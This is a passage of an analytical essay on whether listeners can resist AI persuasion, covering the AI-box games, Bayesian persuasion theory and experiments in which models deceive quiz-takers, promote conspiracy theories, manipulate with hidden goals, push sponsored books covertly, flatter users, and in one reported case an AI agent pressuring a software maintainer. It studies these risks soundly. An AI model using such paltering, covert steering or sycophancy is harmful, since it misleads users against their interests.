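If the players' reports are true, three wins refute the claim that typed words alone can never move someone who has resolved to refuse. They are weak evidence of how often it happens. Even if Yudkowsky's opponents were a random sample of such people, which they weren't, the 95% interval for three wins in five would run from about 15% to 95%. The secrecy is a bigger problem, because some gatekeepers may have given way for reasons that wouldn't apply to a real AI, such as a belief that a win for Yudkowsky would make people take the danger more seriously, and nobody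 outside the games can check. Everyone also knew that nothing would actually escape.

The rule against turning away also removed the listener's power to leave, which is the defence that Tadepalli and Simon think most important. The games therefore test whether people can hold out while they listen, but can't show that an AI could have made anyone sit down for two hours in the first place. Because the persuader was human, the wins aren't evidence of superhuman ability either.

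Yudkowsky later suggested a more public test to Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. In 2025 the writer of its newsletter opened a bet on whether users could persuade the writer to settle it as "yes", and promised to try very hard to settle it as "no". The writer would have put the chance of holding out at about 80%. Users sent cat pictures and threatened bad ratings, and one threatened to cut off his toes. The writer eventually gave in, mostly because of pledges to charity worth about $4,000. It also helped that one persistent user had met the writer in person and had a side-bet with his own son.

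This looks more like a trade than a change of mind, and a critic replied that the writer had a low price. Users who had bet on "no" argued back, and each side tried harder as the other did. An AI trying to persuade someone in private would not usually meet that resistance. Like Yudkowsky's gatekeepers, the writer had agreed to keep listening. The writer admitted that it would have been easy to turn off notifications and settle the bet as "no" at the end of the month, but thought this would have made the experiment pointless.

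### When the argument stops predicting anything

Someone who believes that the listener decides could explain away all of this by saying that the gatekeepers chose to let Yudkowsky out and the newsletter writer preferred the donations. They could also say that if the teacher loses her savings, it is because she found the chatbot convincing, and nobody made her. Every successful act of persuasion ends with a listener accepting something, so this kind of explanation fits all of them, including the ones the argument was supposed to rule out. Manipulators also use it when they remind victims who have second thoughts that the decision was their own.

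Popper insisted that a scientific theory must rule something out. His own account of learning doesn't meet that standard by itself, because it describes how every change of mind happens, whether the new belief is true or false. The optimisation argument also rules nothing out if its supporters explain every failed attempt at persuasion by saying the system wasn't yet good enough.

A version of the listener argument that can fail has to fix its terms before the persuader starts. For example:

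> When adults have said beforehand that they don't want to do a particular thing, an AI will get hardly more of them to do it than a trained human would with the same time and resources, however long developers train the AI. This claim covers adults who know they are talking to an AI with its own aim, and who can leave freely and look things up.

Listeners state their wishes beforehand, so nobody can say afterwards that the listeners already wanted what they were persuaded to do. The comparison with a trained human allows for the few people who will agree to almost anything. Both persuaders have the same resources, so the AI can't win by offering a larger bribe. If the human succeeded with 3% of listeners and the AI with 4%, and further training made no difference, this version of the argument would hold. If the AI reached 8% after a few rounds of training on human listeners and 20% after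 a few more, it would be false.

It also applies to far fewer cases than the slogan does. The teacher who asked about her boiler did not know the chatbot was there to sell her a fund, and she had never said she wanted to keep her savings where they were, because nobody had asked.

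## What a careful listener can and cannot guard against

Suppose the teacher does listen to the chatbot, but thinks hard about everything it tells her. Economists have calculated how far the best possible persuader could move a listener who makes no mistakes in reasoning, which shows how much protection thinking hard could give her.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge only wants to get the verdict right and minds both kinds of mistake equally, so she convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, so if the judge learns nothing more, she acquits everyone.

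The prosecutor can choose which witnesses to call and which tests to order. He has to commit to an investigation before he knows the result, and he must by law report that result in full. The judge knows what he chose and why, and she updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

A perfectly accurate investigation would lead the judge to convict only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a test that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts all 60, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

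The judge acts sensibly. Without the test, she would have acquitted everyone and been right 70 times. With it, she convicts the 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones, acquits the other 40, and is again right 70 times. She is no worse off by her own standard, but the 30 innocent people she convicts are worse off.

### The limit on a perfect persuader

The prosecutor can't convict in more than 60% of cases, because a careful listener's possible future beliefs must average to her present one. If she expected tomorrow's evidence to make her more confident on average, she should already be more confident today. The judge's belief rises to 50% in 60 of 100 cases and falls to zero in the other 40, which averages to the 30% she started with.

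The same reasoning gives a limit for any yes-or-no decision. Call the listener's starting belief *p*, the confidence she needs before she says yes *t*, and the chance that she says yes *q*. Whenever she says yes, her belief is at least *t*. Otherwise it is at least zero. Since her beliefs average *p*,

*q* × *t* ≤ *p*, so *q* ≤ *p* ÷ *t*.

For the judge, this is 30 ÷ 50, or 60%, so no investigation could have done better for the prosecutor.

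The limit is much lower for a wary listener. Suppose the teacher thinks there is a 1% chance that a fund she has never heard of would suit her better than her savings account. She would gain £1,000 if it did and lose £9,000 if it didn't, so she needs to be 90% confident before she moves her money. The chance of persuading her is then at most 1 ÷ 90, or about 1.1%. A persuader who proved the truth to her would succeed 1% of the time, so even the most skilled persuader can add only about a tenth of a percentage point. If the fund is bad for her, the chance that she moves her money is at most about 1 in 900.

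Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the persuader can't gain more by lying, keeping quiet about bad results or communicating in any other way, as long as the listener understands the situation and updates correctly. Talking for longer doesn't help either, because a hundred conversations count as one long investigation. Persuading this listener is therefore like playing noughts and crosses, in that there is a best strategy and more practice can't improve on it.

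The best strategy for persuading a careful listener also involves some candour. Because the prosecutor's test clears 40 defendants beyond doubt, the judge takes its other results seriously. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this to a car salesman who tells some customers that a car isn't for them, which makes the others more willing to buy.

But the limit protects people much less when they have no firm view to start with. If the teacher had thought the fund 45% likely to be better and needed only 50% confidence to move her money, the limit would be 90%. A persuader might also reduce the confidence she needs. If she believes she can take her money back at any time for a small fee, she may be willing to move it at 10% confidence, which would raise her original limit from 1.1% to 10%. A careful listener would ask whether the promise about the fee was true.

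### Facts left out

The limit no longer applies if the listener doesn't account for how the persuader chose what to show her. Suppose ten equally strong, independent facts bear on whether the fund is a good choice, five for and five against. Each favourable fact doubles the odds that it is, and each unfavourable one halves them. The teacher now starts with a 10% probability that the fund is a good choice, or odds of 1 to 9.

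| What the teacher takes into account | Odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Five favourable facts, taken as a fair sample | 32 to 9 | 78% |
| Five favourable facts, and a guess that two unfavourable ones are missing | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| All ten facts | 1 to 9 | 10% |

A careful listener who starts out 10% confident has at most a 13% chance (10 ÷ 78) of ever becoming 78% confident. The chatbot brings the trusting teacher to 78% whenever it can find five favourable facts, without having to say anything false.

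Each side of the dispute is right about a different kind of listener. No amount of skill will sway a listener who has a firm starting belief and corrects for selection. A listener who doesn't correct for it becomes more convinced with every favourable fact the persuader can find and get them to read. If there were twenty facts, ten on each side, a chatbot that listed only the favourable ones would raise the trusting teacher's belief from 10% to 99%. This may be one reason the number of claims predicted persuasion so well in the comparisons with human experts.

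Real listeners move much less than this. In those comparisons, dozens of claims from the AI moved ratings by only about 13 points. The ratings measure agreement with a policy, not a probability, but the gap suggests that people discount much of what they hear, or that many of the claims repeat each other.

### How well people correct for missing facts

In theory, listeners can force a persuader to tell them everything by treating silence as bad news. For example, if restaurants can choose whether to display their hygiene scores, those with the top score will display it. Customers will then infer that a restaurant with no score displayed doesn't have the top one. This gives restaurants with the second-best score a reason to display theirs, and so on down to the worst.

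Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game and found that it only partly works. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they repeatedly got feedback. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice seldom gets feedback on what it left out.

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) made the correction much easier, and many people still failed to make it. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the numbers on the side of 100 they had guessed, but hid some or all of the others. Participants knew this rule and had passed a quiz on it.

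In one round, the first number was 150, which pointed to a high guess. The screen then showed 110, 150 and 110. Participants who had guessed high could work out that the two hidden numbers were below 100 and therefore averaged 70, so the best estimate was 110. Anyone who ignored the hidden numbers would answer 130, the average of the four visible ones. The mean answer was 119. In a comparison group, the computer displayed a 70 for each hidden number, and the mean answer was 110.

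Sixty percent of the participants were best described as either correcting fully for the hidden numbers or ignoring them altogether, rather than correcting halfway. Neglect also cost participants money, as their estimates were worth €6.33 on average, compared with €10.32 in the comparison group. This matters because Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that if persuasion systematically harms listeners, limited rationality is probably part of the reason.

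Enke's other experiments suggest that the hidden numbers often never came to mind. Participants neglected them more when they had more numbers to deal with, or more awkward ones, even though the hidden numbers were just as easy to work out. Neglect fell by about half when a short on-screen reminder told participants to think about the numbers they couldn't see. Feedback on six earlier rounds did not reduce neglect, which seems to conflict with what Jin and colleagues found. The feedback gave only the right answer and what participants would have earned, so they may not have realised why they were wrong.

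These results make long lists of facts look more dangerous, because a listener who is busy reading one has less attention to spare for what it leaves out. They also point to a simple defence, such as a notice beside the chat reminding listeners to consider what the other side would say. People may do better outside the experiments, since averaging numbers is an unfamiliar task and they have far more practice at distrusting salesmen. But they may also do worse, since salesmen don't explain their rule for leaving things out and then check that customers understand it, as the experiments did.

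### Knowing about the bias

Even a listener who always remembers to correct has to know how much to correct by. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) stud’ied this by simulating users who reason perfectly. Each user starts out 50% sure of a false claim and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In every round, the user states an opinion and the chatbot replies with one piece of evidence. Some replies are sycophantic, meaning the chatbot picks the evidence that best supports what the user just said. The researchers counted how many users ever became 99% confident in the false claim.

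When every reply was sycophantic and the chatbot could make things up, half of the trusting users ended up believing the false claim. A chatbot restricted to true facts misled fewer users, but still more than an impartial one did, even when only one in ten of its replies was sycophantic. In each round the chatbot has two facts to choose from, and each has a 40% chance of supporting the false claim. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. The chatbot can therefore show a user who leans towards the false claim a true fact supporting it in most rounds, although most of the facts point the other way.

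This chatbot only agrees with people, rather than promoting a particular claim. A chatbot that always picked the fact favouring the false claim, whatever the user said, would do much more damage. With the same numbers, it would make more than nine in ten trusting users 99% confident in that claim within 100 rounds.

Other simulated users knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and had to work out how often it was. They were far less likely to become confident in the false claim, but some still did. A chatbot that selected true facts misled these users more effectively than one that made facts up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

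The limit explains why so few of the informed users went wrong. Someone who reasons correctly and starts out 50% confident in a false claim has at most about a 1% chance of ever becoming 99% confident in it, averaged over the amounts of sycophancy they thought possible. Chandra and colleagues point out that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. That is a good reason for developers to reduce sycophancy, but it gives little support to the idea that an AI could convince almost anyone of almost anything.

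### When an opponent supplies the missing facts

The trusting teacher would return to 10% if someone who wanted her to keep her savings account showed her the other five facts. Courts and election campaigns rely on this, since each side has a reason to mention what the other leaves out.

Competition between persuaders protects a listener only under certain conditions. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers persuaders whose statements the listener can verify. A sophisticated, well-informed listener may not need a second persuader, because she can draw the right conclusion from what the first one leaves out. For other listeners, competition isn't generally enough, though it can be if the persuaders' interests are sufficiently opposed.

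Two rival funds, for example, both want the teacher to leave her savings account. Each will tell her about the other's high charges, but neither will mention that both could lose a third of their value in a bad year. Her bank has a reason to tell her. Chatbot companies similarly compete for users but all gain if people trust chatbots more. Political campaigns have more directly conflicting interests, at least on the questions that divide them.

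Adding persuaders usually helps the listener. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, show that more competition tends to increase the amount of information revealed, provided that each persuader is free to reveal anything the others could. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models sellers who compete for one customer. Each seller discloses more as rivals join, but they all disclose everything only as the number of sellers approaches infinity. In an experiment with people, reported in *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), a second sender increased the total information and left receivers better off, but they still didn't get all of the information.

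The opponent also has to present as many facts as the chatbot. If a chatbot gives the trusting teacher ten favourable facts and a human adviser has time to give her only three unfavourable ones, seven doublings remain and she ends up at 93%. A second AI could match the chatbot fact for fact, but in a private conversation no opponent knows what the chatbot has told her. She would have to take its claims to the second AI herself, and Enke's results suggest that many people wouldn't think to do that.

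### Where real listeners differ

Kamenica (2019) stresses that the theory concerns people who understand how the information they receive was produced. Most chatbot users don't. They can't see the company's instructions or what it rewarded in training, so they can't tell whether five favourable facts are a fair sample.

They also don't know which facts exist. The teacher in the table knew how strong each fact was, and could have worked out what was missing if she had known there were ten facts. In a LessWrong forum discussion of the theory, also titled *Bayesian persuasion*, one writer expects that even listing the possible states of the world would usually be impossible in practice. For example, someone deciding whether to support a new tax can't tell how many considerations she hasn't heard.

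People also make mistakes when they update their beliefs, and some of these protect them. Cheng and colleagues describe "conservative" listeners, who move only part of the way to the belief that the evidence supports. If the trusting teacher moved half of the way, she would stop at 44% instead of 78%. But she would be just as slow to accept a good argument. Other people update more readily when they like the conclusion, and a persuader who knew this could choose facts with that in mind. According to Cheng and colleagues, de Clippel and Zhang have shown that no mistake in a broad class makes a listener easier to persuade in every situation. A persuader therefore has to learn which mistakes its listeners make.

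The limit also assumes that the listener's wants don't change. If a chatbot gets the teacher to care more about inflation than about risk, it changes how confident she needs to be before she acts, even if her beliefs about the fund stay the same. Experiments that test whether people act against their interests address this more directly than the mathematics does.

Small failures to correct can add up. Suppose the wary teacher, who started at 1%, hears one favourable fact about the fund each month and never wonders what the chatbot has left out. If she remembers every fact and hears nothing against the fund, the odds double each month and she is 91% confident after ten months, enough to move her savings. She would probably forget some facts, though, unless the chatbot repeated them.

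## Whether listeners resist falsehood, flattery and appeals against their interests

Real people are rarely as careful as the judge or as trusting as the teacher, so we need experiments to learn how well they defend themselves. The most useful experiments give listeners a reason to get the answer right, or ask them to act rather than rate a policy.

### Right and wrong answers, with money at stake

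In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct quiz answers while a human or an AI tried to influence most of them. In the main experiment, 888 people each answered ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and future events. Of these, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. For each question, software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz-taker chose the answer they had argued for. Quiz-takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful, and they were not allowed to look anything up.

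| Quiz-taker's partner | Correct when steered towards the right answer | Correct when steered towards the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude helped people more than the human persuaders did, and it also did about twice as much damage when it misled them.

Truth had an advantage of about two to one over falsehood, relative to the number of answers each could change. Claude lowered people's accuracy by 15.1 points when it misled them and raised it by 12.2 when it helped, but people working alone already got 70.2% of the questions right, which left less room to help. Claude's help therefore removed about 41% of the wrong answers (12.2 ÷ 29.8), while its deception removed about 22% of the right ones (15.1 ÷ 70.2). For human persuaders, the figures are 26% and 11%. Some of the advantage may have nothing to do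 with truth, because people who would have got a question wrong were probably less sure of their answer and so easier to persuade.

In a follow-up experiment, another model, DeepSeek v3, was no better than the human persuaders at steering people towards right answers but significantly better at steering them towards wrong ones. However, the human persuaders in this comparison came from the first experiment.

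Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on. On the first question, quiz-takers followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a human, and the lead fell by about one point with each later question. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz-takers had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise, which made Claude about as persuasive as a human.

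This looks like epistemic vigilance. People who noticed Claude arguing for something they knew to be false trusted it less afterwards. Knowing the answers also makes people harder to mislead, but that alone would have produced a similar fall with human persuaders, and there was almost none. However, the quiz-takers could recognise Claude's false arguments only because they knew some of the answers.

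Liu and colleagues also tested five features of Claude's messages together to see which could explain its lead. Only the use of words like "absolutely" and "completely" accounted for a detectable part of it. DeepSeek used such words even more often but was less persuasive overall, so confident wording can't be the whole explanation.

The quiz-takers who followed Claude to a wrong answer lost money because they believed something false, which shows that having money at stake doesn't always protect listeners from persuasion. The result doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about people acting against their own interests, because the human persuaders were ordinary paid participants rather than trained persuaders.

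### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories often matter to those who believe them, and psychologists used to think that evidence rarely changed believers' minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo discuss the evidence with 2,190 believers. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and none as false.

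The journal *Science*, which published the study, has since issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of a problem without retracting the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes inconsistencies in how the researchers applied their screening criteria, which made some published values hard to reproduce. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the researchers say their findings held up in a reanalysis. Later experiments are a better reason to believe the main result. *Just the facts*, a follow-up by the same researchers, tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people, and most versions still reduced belief.

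A chatbot that uses true claims to talk people out of false beliefs might be just as good at talking them into false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested both directions in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory. Their automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

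Those three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. The table gives the average change in belief.

| Version of GPT-4o | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, allowed to invent evidence | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard, allowed to invent evidence | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, because the standard model promoted the theory 97% of the time when told to. In the first two experiments, truth had no advantage on average. Listeners rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it, and judged the two kinds of chatbot about equally unbiased. Similarly, when experts competed with AI, Hackenburg and colleagues found that listeners hardly notice inaccuracy during a conversation.

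True arguments did better in some other ways. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The false arguments mostly persuaded people that there might be some truth to the theory, while the true ones more often led them to abandon it.

Truth also had a large advantage in what people said they would share. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to publish it. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for the theory raised that share by at most 8.8 points, depending on the model, and the increases could be due to chance. People may be more careful about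 what they say in public than what they half-believe in private. However, the posts were only an exercise, and nobody published them.

Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut the effect of promoting a theory by almost two-thirds, while debunking worked about as well as before. This was partly because GPT-4o didn't try to promote the theory in about 15% of these conversations. It often ended up arguing against the theory once it started listing accurate facts. Even when it did try to promote the theory, its effect was only 64% of the standard model's.

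An effect remained because a chatbot can support a false theory with true claims by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out their context, which Costello and colleagues call "paltering". In the first two experiments, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory raised belief by about 11 points. So even listeners who checked every claim they heard would have been at risk.

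More lying didn't reliably produce more belief, either. In the fourth experiment, Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16.1 points when it promoted a theory, and 88.6% of its supporting claims were false. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, though only 40.7% of its supporting claims were false. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

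Some listeners were much easier to move than others. The researchers pooled the four experiments and estimated the gap between a person's belief after hearing the case for a theory and after hearing the case against it. The gap was 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 for the most movable quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in both directions. Frequent AI users were harder to move, and people with more education were slightly harder to move. Age and political views made no reliable difference. Everyone in these experiments started out unsure, so the results don't show how a committed sceptic would respond.

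### Models with instructions to manipulate

Google DeepMind researchers used their company's Gemini 3 Pro to test several kinds of manipulation besides lying. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investments and dietary supplements. The researchers gave one version of the model a hidden goal, such as getting the listener to favour a risky fund, and told it to use manipulative techniques, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. They gave a second version the same hidden goal but didn't tell it to manipulate, and they told it not to deceive anyone. A third group of participants read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to an AI.

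In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained at least one manipulative technique, compared with 8.8% of the second version's. But the two versions were about equally good at changing people's views and getting them to sign a petition, and both did better than the cards.

The results for the other topics were mixed. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views people already leaned towards, but no better at reversing their views or at getting them to stake part of a $1 bonus (or its local equivalent) on the fund. On supplements, it was better at reversing views, and the version without the instruction did worse than the cards at strengthening them. The cards may have been unusually persuasive here because they looked like reviews from other users.

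Akbulut and colleagues also compared the policy conversations with one another. Listeners were persuaded less when the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more when it disparaged other people or made listeners doubt their surroundings, such as the institutions they relied on. These are correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt because the listener is already resisting. They are still consistent with the idea that people recognise a guilt trip and resist it.

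If that is right, repeatedly training a model on its successful attempts would teach it to avoid guilt trips, and its manipulation would become harder to recognise. The DeepMind experiment can't show how people would cope with that, because it tested techniques that people already have names for. Its listeners also had little to lose, because the funds and supplements were fictitious. Ethics committees would not let researchers harm people to test their resistance.

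### Buying what the chatbot recommends

People who use a chatbot to shop have asked for its advice, so they are not on guard against a hidden sales pitch. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly marked one in five of the books on offer as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, and others talked to one of five leading models.

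| How the books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed which books were promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

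The last column is an average score. Each participant named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

The chatbot's instructions mattered far more than the chat format. When it described books neutrally, the chatbot was barely more effective than the search page. Even the chatbots told to persuade rarely made things up. They described sponsored books at greater length and with more enthusiasm, and added caveats to the others. Customers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had described the alternatives unfavorably. This is hard to spot because a lukewarm description looks like honest advice.

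The chatbot's success rate fell by about 20 percentage points, to 40.7%, when its manipulation had to go unnoticed. Listeners' ability to notice manipulation therefore gave them some protection, since a company that fears discovery has to hold its chatbot back. But the lower rate was still well above the 20% expected by chance.

These customers didn't clearly act against their interests. The sponsored books were picked at random from lists of readers' favourites, so they were probably no worse than the rest. The researchers also offered each participant $1 instead of the book. Between 30 and 39% in each group kept the book, and the differences between groups weren't significant. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbot created real enthusiasm, but most participants preferred the dollar. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs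 fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced a persuasive chatbot. Many people will let an adviser decide when they don't much mind which book they get, but they might resist more if the chatbot were recommending a mortgage.

### Signing, giving and refusing

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults, in which AI models tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the welfare of pigs. To sign, people had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7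 in the second. In the first experiment, people also gave the organisation 8 pence more of their bonus.

The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most people to act. In the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight strategies. With so few points, a fairly strong link can't be ruled out in either experiment, since the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and from about −0.6 to 0.8 for the second.

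The results for individual strategies are more convincing. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes, but it was the worst of the eight strategies at getting them to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 points, while a prompt that let the model mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Helping people plan when and how they would act, or leading them through a series of small commitments, also worked better than facts. Claim density may therefore explain changes in opinion but not in behaviour, and ranking persuaders by opinion ratings may be a poor guide to who can get people to act.

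In an exploratory analysis, attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. The AI got these supporters to do something they already approved of. This supports the listener argument, since it suggests that listeners' existing wishes limited what the AI could get them to do. It also shows that a persuader can gain political influence without changing anyone's mind, for example by getting a fifth of a campaign's million inactive supporters to act.

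None of these experiments asked people to do something they had already decided not to do. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported a case outside the laboratory in which an AI agent pressed a software maintainer to reverse a decision, and the maintainer refused. This shows that people can resist such pressure, but one case isn't enough to estimate how many would.

### Agreement without persuasion

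Flattery meets little resistance because people mainly check claims that conflict with what they already think. Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister and thinks she was probably in the right. She will look for flaws in a chatbot's argument that she was wrong, but she is unlikely to check one that supports her view.

The chatbot's agreement can still make her more certain. Suppose she is 70% sure she was right, and believes the chatbot is an impartial judge that is right about four quarrels out of five. Its agreement multiplies her odds by four, from 7 to 3 up to 28 to 3, and she becomes 90% sure. If the chatbot agrees with everybody, its agreement carries no information and she should have stayed at 70%. Her sister might have the same conversation with the chatbot and become 90% sure of the opposite.

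In experiments with about 1,600 people, Myra Cheng and co-authors found that participants who discussed a conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The conspiracy experiments had similar results. Participants had picked theories they found partly credible, and they rated the chatbot that argued for the theory as more collaborative than the one that argued against it. They also trusted AI more after talking to the chatbot that argued for the theory.

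The quiz showed that listeners can learn to distrust an AI once they catch it defending something they know is false. A chatbot that only agrees is much less likely to be caught this way, because it seldom contradicts what the listener believes. Trust in it can keep growing, and a user who is attached to it has another reason not to look for faults. Training on users' approval, which tends to produce flattery, can therefore weaken listeners' defences even if nobody wants to persuade them of anything.

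Since 2025, journalists and doctors have described the most alarming cases, in which people's delusions grew during weeks of conversation with a chatbot that went along with them. These accounts establish that chatbots have affirmed delusional beliefs at length, but not how often this happens or how many of these people would have become ill anyway. Illness can also lead to heavy chatbot use, because someone in a manic episode may sleep little and spend the night typing to a chatbot. Researchers can't ethically test this by trying to make people delusional. Simulations by Chandra and colleagues show that constant agreement could push even a careful reasoner towards a false belief, but not that it caused any particular illness.

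### Warnings, labels and corrections

If people don't notice manipulation on their own, telling them about it might help. The book experiment tested a strong version of this idea by warning participants that the chatbot would promote some products and labeling each of those products "Sponsored". The share who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, but this could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The warning and labels may have helped somewhat, but they left most of the chatbot's influence in place.

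Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them to what the chatbot was telling them. A label shows that a product is sponsored, but not that the chatbot is being unfair to the product next to it. Some chatbots presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. Gallegos and colleagues found that telling people an AI wrote a message doesn't help them much either. Knowing that an AI wrote an argument doesn't help people judge whether it is sound.

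Corrections worked far better. After the conversations that promoted a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI might have used false information. A second AI then rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before either conversation. In the second, one participant's confidence that the government controls people's behaviour with aircraft trails rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10% after the correction.

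This correction was close to the best possible because it came within minutes, answered exactly what the listener had heard, and followed an admission that the chatbot might have misled them. Outside an experiment, the company behind a deceptive chatbot won't provide such a correction, and nobody else has the transcript needed to write one. Correcting false claims also doesn't counter a case built from true ones.

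The instruction to use only accurate claims protected people without any effort on their part, but the developer has to impose it. GPT-5.2's disobedience shows that a company can build a similar restraint into a model, but the behaviour of the other three leading models shows that many companies had not. Someone who wants to deceive people can choose a model without the restraint, or remove it.

### Which defences hold

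The claim that listeners can judge what they hear is only partly true. They judge well when they know something about the subject, as the quiz-takers did, and they become warier of a speaker they have caught saying something false. They judge badly when the facts are unfamiliar, when true facts are selected to favor one side, when the advice concerns something they don't care much about, and probably when the speaker agrees with them.

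The evidence better supports the claim that people rebuild ideas in their own minds and can still criticise them afterwards. Participants whom an AI had just persuaded of a conspiracy theory gave it up when they heard good reasons to, so the AI had not made the belief immune to argument. But this protects people only if they hear those reasons, and a chatbot they trust more than any other source could keep them from doing so.

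These experiments hardly tested the claim that people won't knowingly do what they have resolved not to do, though almost nothing in them contradicts it. The quiz-takers who lost money didn't know they were losing it, the readers had no strong preference between books, and the petitions mostly drew people who already supported them.

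## What happens when people are free not to listen

Almost all the listeners in these experiments had signed up for a study and earned money for having the conversation. Outside a study, a persuader has to reach people, get them to reply, change their minds, and hope the change lasts until they vote, give or sign. These steps form a chain, and a rough formula for the result is

average shift among everyone targeted = share who see the message × share of those who engage × effect of a conversation × share of the effect that lasts.

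The factors multiply, so one very small factor makes the whole result small. Getting people to act is a further step, and the petition experiments showed that the conversations that change attitudes most aren't always the ones that lead to action.

Simon and Tadepalli both think the chain fails at an early step. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks getting someone's attention is difficult and changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. He expects these obstacles to limit good uses of AI persuasion as well as bad ones, so a health service trying to talk people out of smoking would face them too.

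Tadepalli describes the experiments as "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants volunteer their attention and trust the AI as a source by default. He also suspects that people willing to take part don't hold their beliefs very strongly. This is a guess, since many people join paid studies for the money. Hackenburg and colleagues partly agree about attention. They point out that the number of people who see a piece of digital content varies far more than its power to persuade each of them, so exposure can matter more than skill for influencing a large population.

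### How many people reply

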